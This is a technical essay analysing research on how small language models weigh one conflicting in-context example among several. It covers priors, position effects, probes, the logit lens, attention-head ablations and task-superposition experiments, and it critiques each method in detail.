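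This argument doesn't depend on the choice of 3. However much each example counts, the lead of six in a 7 to 1 prompt beats any prior that a lead of four can beat. At 5 to 1 the lead is four, so the correct rule should beat the outlier's about as reliably as it does with four clean examples. A fixed prior can therefore explain losses at 3 to 1, but not at 5 to 1 or 7 to 1 in a model that handles four clean examples almost perfectly. It could explain those losses too if each example counted for less as the prompt grew. With the discount described earlier, in which N examples together count as N^(1−α), α would have to exceed about 0.58 before a 7 to 1 prompt favoured the correct rule less than four clean examples do.

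The 58-point loss is also hard to explain by a prior. If a prior favours subtraction strongly enough for a subtraction outlier to beat an addition majority, subtraction also wins when the roles are reversed, where it is the right answer. A prior can therefore make the outlier's rule win in at most one prompt of each such pair, so the loss from following outliers can't exceed 50 points if every pairing is equally common. The excess over 50 is not conclusive, because 58 is the worst result from 72 combinations of model, prompt length and position, each with 180 comparisons, and other kinds of error may have added to it. Still, even a loss near 50 points would require a very strong prior.

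The observed average loss of 16 points probably matches the proportional account only by coincidence. The outlier makes up 25% of four examples, 16.7% of six and 12.5% of eight. If a model followed the outlier that often and every position counted equally in the average, the loss would be 16.7 points. But Jiao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a model that gave the majority's answer a probability of 75% and the outlier's 25% would output the majority's answer every time and lose nothing. The observed average also mixes two tasks and four models, which is another reason to doubt that the match is meaningful.

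The remaining account is position. Jiao and colleagues found that the same kind of corruption did more damage on some lines than on others, which the other three accounts don't predict. Small differences between lines may not be due to position, because the random seeds also varied with position, so prompts with the outlier on different lines may contain different digits. With 180 comparisons per position, a gap of less than about eight points between two lines could easily be chance.

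Even so, for position alone to explain the result at 7 to 1, the outlier would need more than seven times the weight of each other example. Combining position with a prior requires less extreme values of both. If the outlier counts as much as four ordinary examples, the majority's lead at 7 to 1 falls from six to three. With each example again worth a factor of 3, the prior needed to overturn that lead falls from 729 to 27. Unequal weights and a moderate prior together fit these results better than either does alone, though the experiment did not measure the two separately.

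Other work on position often concerns a different effect. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025), which Jiao and colleagues cite, moved the whole block of examples within the prompt and found gains of up to 6 points from putting it at the start. This doesn't show which example within the block matters most. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, changed the order of the examples themselves. On 69 problems where some example had the same answer as the question, accuracy was up to 47 points lower when that example came first than when it came later. This may be the same tendency to repeat recent answers that GPT-3 showed with film reviews. It could affect the invented-word task, where the model can repeat a colour from the examples, but it can't explain why a model subtracts.

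### Chance accuracy does not mean a neutral start

The low scores in the first column of the table show that the models need the examples. As the previous section noted, the models may still prefer one rule before they see any examples.

The 60 text questions that Zong and colleagues published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, make this concrete. They consist of 20 pairs of digits, each used once with every operation. A model that always adds gets all 20 addition questions right. It also gets two subtraction questions right, 5 ? 0 and 9 ? 0, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result. Its score is 22 out of 60, or 37%, exactly what Qwen3 4B scored. A model that always subtracts also gets 22, and one that picks an operation at random averages 36%. (Jiao and colleagues used 60 questions too, but their sample question, 6 ? 3, is not in the file, so they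 may have used other pairs. The argument holds for any set with equal numbers of each operation.)

With only 60 questions, the standard error is about 6 points, so the four models' scores, from 32% to 42%, are compatible with both random guessing and always using the same operation. The same is true of larger models. On the image version of the task, Zong and colleagues report that the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision scores 33.3% without examples, as would a model that always multiplies.

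The answers would be much more informative than the accuracy. Recording which operation each answer fits would distinguish a neutral model, which would add in about 20 of the 60 questions, from a strongly biased one, which would add in nearly all of them. For the invented words, scores of 3% to 8% confirm that the models have no memorised meaning for "zandolex". They could still assign a higher probability to "blue" than to "purple" because it is a more common word.

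### Which rule was the outlier

Jiao and colleagues report losses by model, task, prompt length and position, but not by which operation the majority followed and which the outlier followed. Suppose addition, subtraction and multiplication are each the outlier's rule in a third of the prompts. An average loss of 16 points could then mean 16 points in each group, or 48 points when the outlier uses addition and none otherwise. The first pattern would suggest that models give outliers too much weight whatever their rule, and the second would suggest a prior for addition. The published averages are consistent with both patterns, but the existing outputs should be enough to tell them apart.

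Some lines may also fit two rules. According to Hugging Face's *VL-ICL Bench* page, the benchmark draws on all pairs of digits from 0 to 9, and neither that page nor Jiao and colleagues mention removing ambiguous ones. Of the 80 pairs left for use as examples, 2 ? 2 and eight pairs that end in zero fit more than one operation. When addition competes with subtraction, the outlier's "wrong" answer would therefore equal the right one in one case out of ten. There would also be a 27% chance that at least one of three majority lines supported both rules, which would reduce the majority's effective lead. If Jiao and colleagues sampled this way, ambiguous outliers hide some of the loss and ambiguous majority lines add to it. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a loss at 7 to 1.

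### Reasoning before the answer

The accounts describe how a model weighs examples when it answers immediately, but in this experiment the models wrote out their reasoning first. The instruction told them to think step by step, and Jiao and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces a longer chain of reasoning before the answer. A model can then name the operation on each line and count the lines in its written reasoning. It can also make mistakes there. Once it has written that the operation is subtraction, every later token depends on that sentence, so a slight preference at one point may determine the answer. Some of the study's measurements of layers and heads use a different prompt, which asks for the operation directly, so they may not describe the process that produced these errors.

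The instruction also includes no warning that an example may be wrong. A model that treats all four lines as correct has to find an interpretation that fits them all, such as an operation that changes from line to line, and guess which operation applies to the question. That would be a sensible response to a misleading prompt, but none of the accounts covers it.

Scoring could also add errors. Jiao and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens. If no answer followed the requested marker, their program looked for a phrase such as "Final answer", then for a number after an equals sign, and finally took the last number in the response. A model that keeps returning to the odd line could hit the cap while trying out subtraction, and the program might record 3 as its answer. This seems more likely with conflicting prompts than with clean ones. The paper doesn't report how many responses hit the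 cap, so the size of the problem is unknown.

They did measure uncertainty during the reasoning, using the average entropy of the next token, which is zero when the model is certain. In Qwen3 4B, it rose from 0.095 to 0.116 nats when they introduced an outlier. The rise is consistent with the model being less certain which rule to apply. But the average covers every token, including routine ones, so it is a poor measure of how close the choice was when the model named the operation.

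We also can't assume that reasoning made the models more careful. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found in four games that poorly structured reasoning can make models worse at inferring rules. This may be partly because the reasoning text separates the examples from the answer. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), performance improved substantially when the reasoning text came before the examples. If a model weights examples by their distance from the answer, a long chain of reasoning could change how much each example counts. Running the same prompts with and without reasoning would show how much of the 16-point loss depends on reasoning.

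### Larger models

Nobody appears to have published a replication on larger models by early October 2026. The nearest test is *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and asked for a Python function that implements it. A task counted as solved if the function was right on ten new cases. At the lowest noise level, one of the ten examples was wrong, and the prompt warned that some examples might be wrong.

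A single wrong example can evidently hurt larger models too, but the effect varies by model and task. When models wrote the function without reasoning first, one wrong example cut DeepSeek-V3's score on Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places, from 50.0% to 24.3%. GPT-4o's score on the same ciphers rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's loss on the ciphers shrank from 25.7 points to 4.0, but its loss on rules for transforming lists of numbers grew from 2.3 points to 6.4.

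In the cipher and list tasks, though, the wrong examples contained random characters or numbers and followed no rival rule that the model could have adopted, so these results concern tolerance of noise more than a choice between rules. The arithmetic task is closer to the puzzle. The hidden rule was addition in base 7, 8 or 9, and the wrong example was an ordinary sum in base 10. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 lost 6, 13 and 14 points in the three bases. A prior for ordinary addition is an obvious possible explanation, but Li and colleagues did not run the reverse case, with nine ordinary sums and one in base 8. When GPT-4o failed in bases 7 and 9, it persistently described the rule as base 8 or as an ordinary sum plus a constant. Those errors suggest that the model favoured familiar patterns, but neither description matches the rule behind the wrong example.

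The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 tasks on a cipher that reverses the alphabet, both with clean examples and with one wrong example. The equal totals hide changes in 30 tasks, of which 15 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which Jiao and colleagues largely avoid in their experiment by using greedy decoding. Even so, a small net loss in a larger model would not by itself show that the model had ignored the wrong example.

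Small models can respond to the number of votes on each side when the votes are easier to see. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model saw the answers of seven other models, zero to five of which were right. Models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed to the wrong answer in 27.8% of cases when none of the seven were right, 25.2% when two were, and 3.5% when four were. This looks much more like a majority vote than anything in the operator task, perhaps because the model saw answers directly and did not have to infer a rule from each vote. Models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed in only 7.1% of cases when none of the seven were right, and their rate fell as soon as one was.

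## One wrong example among several: layers and attention heads

The accuracy losses could come from a prior for some operations, extra weight on some lines, misread lines, or a combination of these. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked inside the same four models for the layers that represent the two rules, the depth at which the model begins to favour one rule, and the attention heads that let the outlier affect the answer. For much of this work, they replaced the sum in the prompt with a question asking which operation the question mark represents, and offered plus, minus and multiplication as choices. The next token should then name the rule, and the model has no chance to reason first.

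### Probes for the presence of a rule

For each operation, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at every layer, using 600 prompts. The operation appeared in 300 of these prompts, with 75 prompts each for one, two, three and all four examples. All 300 had the same positive label, regardless of how many examples used the operation. The other 300 prompts didn't contain it. They shuffled the examples so that the probes could not rely on position.

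They then applied the probes to prompts with either four clean examples or three clean examples and one outlier. On clean prompts, confidence was high for the correct rule and low for the others at all depths. With an outlier, confidence in the outlier's rule rose well above the baseline, but the probes could still read the correct rule. Both rules emerged most clearly in the early to middle layers, roughly 5 to 20, and confidence levelled off after that.

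So the models identify the outlier's rule and retain it. The probes can't reveal much more, because their training labels did not distinguish one subtraction from four. On a prompt with three additions and one subtraction, a perfect probe for addition and a perfect probe for subtraction would both output yes. The probes therefore couldn't distinguish a model that counts the examples of each operation from one that only represents which operations occur.

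The probes may be more confident about the majority's rule, but that wouldn't show that the model keeps a tally. Suppose the model recognises the operation on each line with probability 0.7 and leaves a separate trace of every line it recognises. The single subtraction then leaves a trace in 70% of prompts, and at least one of the three additions does in 97% (1 − 0.3³). To look for a tally, researchers would have to train a probe to predict the number of examples for each rule. Such a probe could add up separate traces itself, so they would also have to shift the vector along the probe's direction and check whether the model's choice changes.

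A probe could also fit the 600 labels without finding anything general, because each vector contains more numbers than there were training prompts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews controls for this, including tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. The low confidence for absent rules suggests that the probes did learn something about operations. Jiao and colleagues also used a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero, but they don't report a control task.

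The models also do not necessarily use the rules present in layers 5 to 20. In the image models studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes could read a count of objects from final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer.

### When the names of the rules emerge

Jiao and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the models begin to favour a rule. At each layer they recorded the highest probability of any token that matches or begins the rule's name. A token for "m" would count towards both minus and multiplication, but judging by the zeros below, this probably made little difference. The table gives some of their averages for a model not named in the paper's table. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

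| Row, counted back from the latest layer | Clean: correct rule | Clean: other rule | One outlier: correct rule | One outlier: outlier's rule | Outlier's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.393 | 0.221 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 36% |
| 7 | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.371 | 0.193 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.232 | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.126 | 45% |
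| 10 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 49% |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | n/a |

Neither name has any noticeable probability until the late layers, where both emerge together. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models resolve the conflict in those layers.

When the logit lens finds nothing in the early layers, though, that is weak evidence that nothing happened there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens did. But the late rise is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. In a 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible* (2026), the tuned lens raised next-token accuracy in the first four layers by about 6 points, and accuracy still climbed much faster in the later layers,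 by 5.3 points per layer against 1.5 earlier. Jiao and colleagues did not report a tuned lens, so it is unclear how much of the apparent early inactivity in their models is real.

The last column suggests a different reading from theirs. The balance between the rules may be largely set by the time the lens can detect their names, with the last layers then determining how much total probability the model assigns to the two names as the next token. If the late layers were choosing between the rules, the outlier's share should move steadily towards 0% or 100%. Instead, it starts near one half, when the names are barely visible, and then stays between 34% and 43% over the last eight rows, with no clear trend, while the combined probability of the two names swings between 0.09 and 0.81.

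In the latest layer, the outlier's rule gets 36% of the probability that goes to the two rules, although it appears in only 25% of the examples. A strict majority vote would give it almost nothing. The proportional account predicts 25%, which is closer but still too low, and it correctly predicts zero for a rule that no example shows. The coin version of that account predicts 33% for the outlier's rule, but it also predicts 1/6, or 17%, for the absent rule after four clean examples, where the table shows 0.000.

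A Bayesian predictor that assumes a single true rule has the opposite problem. Since 0.000 means less than 0.0005, four clean examples favour the correct rule by at least 1,000 to 1. With equal priors and equal weights, a lead of two examples should favour it by at least the square root of that, about 32 to 1, which leaves the outlier's rule with at most about 3%. So none of these simple predictors matches both halves of the table, assuming the averages describe a typical prompt.

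### What the averages can hide

That assumption may well be false. The averages of 0.393 for the correct rule and 0.221 for the outlier's rule would arise if the model gave those probabilities on every prompt. They would also arise if it gave the correct rule 0.614 and the outlier's rule zero on 64% of prompts, and the reverse on the other 36%. Greedy decoding would pick the correct rule on every prompt in the first case, but the outlier's rule on 36% of prompts in the second.

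A split between prompts could come from the outlier's position or from a prior over the operations. If the outlier always won on one of the four lines and won 15% of the time on the others, its average share would be 36%, which the position account could explain. Three operations can be paired as majority and outlier in six ways, and if a prior made the outlier's rule always win in two of them and never in the rest, its average share would be 33%. Separating the results by line and by pairing would distinguish these cases, and a histogram of the log-odds for individual prompts would show whether there is a split at all.

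Such splits occur inside transformers. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) measured the entropy of models' internal vectors for each prompt in a medical chatbot dataset, and in the middle layers the values fell into two distinct groups. The cause is unknown. An average over all the prompts would have hidden the two groups.

The probe curves have the same weakness. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each rule is readable on 60% of the prompts with an outlier. Both could then be readable together on as few as 20% of those prompts. So the finding that the models encode both rules at once also depends on how the confidence varies from prompt to prompt.

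### Heads that react to the outlier

Jiao and colleagues proposed a two-phase hypothesis based on the probe and lens results. In the first phase, conflict creation, heads in early to middle layers bring the outlier's rule into the computation, giving some lines more influence than others. In the second, conflict resolution, late heads select one of the rules, which is sometimes the outlier's. The researchers defined a score for each phase and searched for the heads that scored highest.

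For the first phase they measured two things at the last token before the answer. They call it the query forerunner token, following *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, which identifies such tokens as the places where a model encodes the text before them. If o is a head's output vector there, the two measurements for line p are

A(p) = total attention from the last token to line p / number of tokens in line p

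S(p) = ‖o(corrupted) − o(clean)‖ / (‖o(clean)‖ + ε).

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A(p) is the average attention per token. S(p) is the relative change in the head's output when line p becomes the outlier, averaged over the wrong rules that could appear there. The vulnerability score is the product A(p) × S(p). For example, if a head's average attention is 0.03 and its output has length 10 and moves by a vector of length 4, its score is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012. The two measurements were only weakly correlated across heads, and Jiao and colleagues took this as a reason to use both.

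A head that treats all four lines equally can also score high, if it attends heavily to each one and passes on its rule. A majority vote needs heads like that, because the tally would be wrong if their output stayed the same when an addition became a subtraction.

The corruption changes a number as well as a rule. Replacing the 9 in 7 ? 2 = 9 with 5 will alter the output even of a head that only carries the result forward. A useful comparison would replace the line with a different addition and measure how much the output changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a similar control in its patching experiments, taking the replacement vectors from prompts that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. Any effect that remains after accounting for this control must come from something other than the particular tokens.

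In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads with the highest vulnerability scores clustered in what Jiao and colleagues call early to middle layers. They report in their appendix that most of these heads are before layer 30, but the model has only 36 layers, so most would be there even if they were scattered at random.

### Heads that stop supporting the correct rule

The score for the second phase uses logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the model's final matrix to find how much the head adds directly to the logit of each token. Let c(r) be what a head adds to the logit for the name of rule r. Jiao and colleagues define susceptibility in words, and it amounts to

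susceptibility = [c(correct) − c(outlier's)] on the clean prompt − [c(correct) − c(outlier's)] on the corrupted prompt.

If a head favours plus over minus by 0.5 on the clean prompt and minus over plus by 0.2 on the corrupted one, its susceptibility is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. The most susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were in late layers, including head 29 in layer 30 and head 5 in layer 31.

A head can score high without making a mistake. One outlier among four examples cuts the majority's lead from four to two, so a head that accurately tracks the lead should reduce its support for the correct rule. Switching to the outlier's rule is stronger evidence of a mistake. Jiao and colleagues illustrate this behaviour too, but their score doesn't distinguish it from a justified drop in support.

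The late location is partly due to the method. Logit attribution counts only what a head adds directly to the output, but an early head may act mostly through later ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured this indirect effect in the base version of Qwen3-4B, using prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as foo and bar. Twenty heads that read the earlier labels carried about 60% of the difference between paired prompts, but only about a third of their effect reached the output directly. The rest passed through late attention heads and feedforward blocks. A head could therefore be a main cause of the outlier's success and still have a low susceptibility score.

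Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the two groups of heads are connected. In Qwen3-4B, masking the top vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility of the top late heads significantly more than masking random heads did. This is consistent with the earlier heads passing information to the later ones. A majority vote would produce the same result, because the late heads can't respond to an outlier if masking keeps information about it from reaching them.

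### What happened when the researchers removed the heads

Neither score shows that a head causes errors, so Jiao and colleagues masked the top heads and reran the models on corrupted arithmetic prompts. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent. "Random" means they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Masked heads | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
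| Qwen3 0.6B | Vulnerability | 1.58 ± 1.57 | 4.91 ± 1.55 | 8.49 ± 1.58 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Susceptible | 10.33 ± 1.48 | 8.41 ± 1.18 | 8.21 ± 1.50 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Random | −0.85 ± 0.42 | −2.34 ± 0.38 | −4.67 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | Vulnerability | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 0.88 ± 0.66 | 1.58 ± 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | Susceptible | 1.58 ± 0.90 | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 1.94 ± 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | Random | −0.44 ± 0.20 | −2.07 ± 0.85 | −4.24 ± 1.03 |
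| Llama 3.2 3B | Vulnerability | −0.03 ± 1.47 | 11.12 ± 1.34 | 8.21 ± 1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Susceptible | 0.93 ± 1.46 | 4.34 ± 1.42 | 1.33 ± 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random | −0.67 ± 0.39 | −2.15 ± 0.52 | −4.38 ± 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vulnerability | 3.89 ± 1.39 | 4.63 ± 1.39 | 1.97 ± 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Susceptible | 1.30 ± 1.43 | 2.00 ± 1.41 | 1.38 ± 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | −0.93 ± 0.41 | −2.56 ± 0.36 | −4.92 ± 0.53 |

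Masking random heads always lowered accuracy, and masking the selected heads raised it in 23 of 24 cases. The scores do pick out heads that differ from the average head. But the improvement of over 10% cited in the paper's abstract appears in only two of the 24 cases, and the median improvement is about 2%. In five cases the change is smaller than its margin of error.

These are also relative gains. If a model gets 70% of the corrupted prompts right, a gain of 11.12% raises that to about 78%, and a gain of 1.94% to about 71%. The 1.94% gain is the best result for Qwen3-4B, the model that followed the outlier's rule in 81% of its flipped answers. Two of Qwen3-4B's values recur exactly, one of them three times, which suggests that masking changed only a few answers.

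The results for Llama 3.2 are also odd because masking its top five vulnerability heads did nothing, but masking the next three as well produced the largest gain in the table. If heads with higher scores contributed more to the errors, masking the first five should have helped more than adding the next three.

The most important missing control is the same ablation on clean prompts. Without it, we can't tell whether these heads mishandle conflicts or lower accuracy in general. The largest gain for each model follows its clean accuracy with four examples in reverse order:

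| Model | Clean accuracy, 4 examples | Largest gain from masking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 11.12% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84% | 10.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 4.63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99% | 1.94% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, but this is what we would expect if masking corrected ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by the outlier. Removing some heads does help even when the examples agree with one another. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found 24 heads that write against the most recent label. With consistent examples, masking all 24 together nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, but left the model biased towards the latest one.

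Random heads are also a stricter control when they come from the same layers as the selected heads, as in Gao and Gao's experiments. Jiao and colleagues do not mention matching by layer. If they drew random heads from the whole model, part of the difference between the effects of removing selected and random heads could come from depth, since removing an early head may disturb more of the later computation.

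Jiao and colleagues say only that they masked the heads, without specifying how, and the method also affects how to interpret the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a head's output to zero removes both its average output and the part that varies with the prompt, while replacing the output with its average removes only the varying part. If a head pushes towards subtraction on every prompt, zeroing removes that push and averaging leaves it in place. Running both versions would help to separate a constant preference, or prior, from a reaction to the examples.

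Small gains don't prove a small role, either, because later layers may compensate, as they did in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). The work may also be spread across too many heads for an experiment with ten to detect. In Gao and Gao's study, no single head had much influence, but groups of 20 or more had large effects. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads.

### The same heads in a different task

Jiao and colleagues repeated the search on the invented-word task. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, but only 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads were. They conclude that conflict resolution is fairly general and that the first phase depends more on the task. Both overlaps are well above chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.35 heads on average if drawn from the whole model, and about 2 if drawn from the last six layers.

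They then masked the ten heads that were most susceptible on the invented-word task while the models did arithmetic. Accuracy under corruption rose by an average of 3.80% across the models. Masking the ten heads chosen on the arithmetic task itself raised it by an average of 3.2%, so choosing heads on the task being tested brought no advantage.

This could mean that the models have a general mechanism for resolving conflicts, or the shared heads may do something simpler, such as copying words. The colours appear in the invented-word prompts, and the rule-naming prompt lists plus, minus and multiplication, so copying can supply the answer in both cases, though not for a sum. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that late heads copy false labels, which would fit the copying explanation.

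### Evidence for unequal weights

Masking the vulnerability heads also made the drop in accuracy depend less on which line was the outlier. Jiao and colleagues define this position bias as the variance of the drop across lines. It fell by 11.95% to 22.50%, depending on the model and the number of masked heads. Gaps in accuracy shrink by less, because variance is in squared units. Even the largest fall in variance reduces a typical 20-point gap between lines only to about 17.6 points.

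Some of this fall in variance could occur without any change in how the model weights the lines. If masking reduced every loss by 11%, the variance would fall by 21%. In Qwen3-4B, the variance fell by 22.50% but accuracy rose by only 0.88%. Given 99% accuracy on clean prompts, a uniform reduction could explain both figures only if the average loss was no more than about 7 points. If the loss was larger, masking probably made the model weight the lines somewhat more evenly, though the paper gives no variance figures for masking random heads.

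If the position account is right, an outlier should do the most damage on the lines that get the most weight in the vulnerability heads. Jiao and colleagues measured both the weights and the damage but don't report whether they match. The evidence for unequal weights would be much stronger if they did, and if masking a head reduced the damage mainly on the line that head weights most.

Masking attention heads barely changed the model's uncertainty during reasoning. Masking five vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B reduced the average next-token entropy from 0.1161 to 0.1148 nats, reversing 6% of the increase caused by the outlier. Masking five susceptible heads brought it to 0.1120, reversing 20%. The standard deviations are about 0.02, as large as the whole increase, although Jiao and colleagues describe both figures as approaching the clean baseline.

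### The case against activation patching

Jiao and colleagues rejected activation patching for finding susceptible heads because, as described earlier, it makes an early head that only detects the outlier look as if it resolves the conflict. The method otherwise seems well suited to testing the two phases, since every corrupted prompt has a clean counterpart.

The simplest kind of patching does have this problem, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences, had already introduced a remedy called path patching. The researchers replaced one head's output and froze every other head at its original value, so no later head could respond to the change. Applied to the puzzle, this would measure what a late head contributes to the choice between 9 and 3 without attributing later heads' effects to an early head.

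Freezing the later components separates the phases, and Gao and Gao did this when they traced how much of their twenty heads' effect passed through the last layers. Reversing the direction of the patch would not be enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes patching clean vectors into a corrupted run, which shows what is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, from patching corrupted vectors into a clean run, which shows what is necessary to maintain it. An early head that detects the outlier would stand out in both directions, because its corrupted output would bring the conflict into the clean run.

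The objection to patching also does not apply to vulnerability heads. These heads are supposed to bring the conflict in, so replacing their output with a clean one should remove it. Patching them one line at a time would test the first phase more directly than multiplying attention by sensitivity does.

### Why the two scores cannot find a prior

Both main accounts are compatible with a division into early and late phases, and the layers and heads would look much the same under either. In a majority vote, early heads could collect the rule of each line, perhaps with unequal weights, and late heads could support the rule with the higher total. With a prior, the early heads could collect the same evidence, and a later part of the model could add a constant preference for addition.

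The method makes it even harder to tell them apart, because both scores compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for plus on every prompt, whatever the examples show. Its output doesn't change when an outlier appears, so its sensitivity and vulnerability score are both zero. Its preference also cancels out of the susceptibility formula, because it is the same on both sides. A head that held the model's entire prior would therefore rank at the bottom on both scores, and Jiao and colleagues would not have selected it for ablation. Their search also covered only attention heads, so it would miss a prior stored in the feedforward blocks.

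Researchers could still use the logit attributions by averaging them across prompts instead of subtracting them. For each head and feedforward block, they could calculate its contribution to "plus" less its contribution to "minus", then average this difference over equal numbers of prompts with three additions and one subtraction and prompts with three subtractions and one addition. If the outlier appears equally often on each line, the examples' influence should largely cancel, leaving a constant preference. Researchers could then remove that preference and apply the test for a prior described earlier, in which the log-odds should shift by the same amount whatever the example counts.

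## Two tasks mixed in different proportions

Jiao and colleagues always used a single outlier, and in their layer readings the outlier's rule took 36% of the probability that went to the two rules. This gives one point on the curve of a rule's probability against its share of the examples. On the proportional account, the probability is close to the share, so the curve is a straight line. On a majority vote, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway mark. Xiong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of mixtures in different proportions in October 2024. They call the rules "tasks" and the effect they found "task superposition".

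They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, large models that are now more than two years old. Each prompt contained 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set of prompts, the answer to 91 + 83 could be the numeral 174 or the same number in English, French or Spanish words. In another, the answer to a country's name could be its capital, its continent or the name in upper case. The other two sets involved copying or adding two numbers, and giving a word's first or last letter in lower or upper case.

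In every set, each model's median probability over 100 prompts was well above zero for at least two tasks. In one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. So a model can divide its probability between tasks within a single prompt, which the averages from Jiao and colleagues could not show.

A vote does not easily explain this, even though equal numbers of examples make the vote a tie. Missing a single line would put some task ahead by one example, and at e = 0.1 the Bayesian formula would favour that task by 9 to 1. Over 60 or 80 lines the model is likely to misread a few, so if it gave each example that much weight, it would usually put nearly all its probability on one task.

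### Small models trained on one task at a time

The closest match to the proportional account came from small models. Xiong and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 with about 86 million parameters from scratch on eight tasks. Each input was a string of eight different characters. The first task was to output the first character, the second task was to output the second, and so on. Every training prompt showed one randomly chosen task. They then gave the model prompts that mixed examples of the second and sixth tasks in varying ratios. They did the same with a model that had learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, mixing examples of "plus 2" and "plus 6".

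The output probabilities roughly followed the mixture, although neither model had trained on a mixed prompt. At an even split, each answer got about half the probability, which a tied vote could also produce. But the probabilities changed gradually on either side of the midpoint, which is evidence against a vote. The gradual change also counts against the Bayesian formula with e = 0.1, which favours the majority by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, when the examples are split 12 to 8. A prior can't explain the curve either, because all the tasks were equally common in training.

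Giving each example less weight doesn't rescue the formula. If a share λ of N examples follows rule A, and each example has weight c = log((1 − e)/e), then with equal priors

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cN(2λ − 1))).

For this curve to be as steep at the midpoint as the straight line, cN has to equal 2. Rule A then gets only 88% when every example follows it, whereas a model trained entirely on such prompts should be nearly certain. The models of Jiao and colleagues combined the same two features: near certainty about the rule with clean examples, and a large share for a single outlier. (The small models' curves may not be quite straight. An appendix mentions "a sigmoid shape" in the experiments, without specifying which.)

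It is less clear what this tells us about language models in general. In training, the examples always agreed, and any one of them was enough to identify the task. A model could do equally well by averaging the examples, taking a vote or following only the last one. Training gave it no reason to handle conflicts in any particular way, so the proportional response may simply arise because attention averages its inputs.

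A model that followed only the last example could produce the same graph. If 30% of the shuffled examples show the second task, the last example shows it in 30% of prompts, so the second task's answer gets 30% on average. Looking at individual prompts would reveal the difference.

### Unequal answers to equal numbers of examples

The large pretrained models divided their probability unevenly. In the addition prompts, Llama-3 70B favoured numerals and Qwen-1.5 72B favoured English words. GPT-3.5 did not strongly favour any one form in those prompts, but it strongly favoured the capital in the country prompts.

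These preferences are evidence for a prior. Each task had 20 examples, so the proportional account predicts equal shares, and the random order should cancel most effects of position over 100 prompts. In the Bayesian formula, equal counts make the term for the examples zero, which leaves only the ratio of the priors. The preferred task is also often one that is plausibly more common in ordinary text. Sums probably end in numerals more often than in words, and a country's name probably appears more often with its capital than with its continent.

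However, a preferred answer isn't necessarily a preferred rule. Xiong and colleagues measured the probability of each task's correct answer, which is approximately

p(answer) = p(task | prompt) × p(answer | task, prompt).

The second factor falls when a task is difficult. Suppose a model gives each of four tasks a probability of 25%, but adds correctly 96% of the time in numerals and 50% of the time in French words. The two correct answers then get 24% and 12.5%, which looks like a preference for numerals of nearly two to one. Something like this probably happened with the letters. All three models gave the last-letter answers almost no probability, and wrong answers got a relatively large share. A prior for first letters would have moved that probability to the first-letter answers instead. Wrong answers got very little probability in the prompts about copying and adding, so a preference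 there would be better evidence for a prior.

The format of an answer also affects its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Number words usually need more tokens than a numeral, and at 95% per token, a six-token answer keeps only 74% of its task's probability. A number can also have more than one correct spelling, such as "one hundred seventy-four" and "one hundred and seventy-four", but the scoring counts only one of them. Length can't explain why Qwen favoured English words over numerals.

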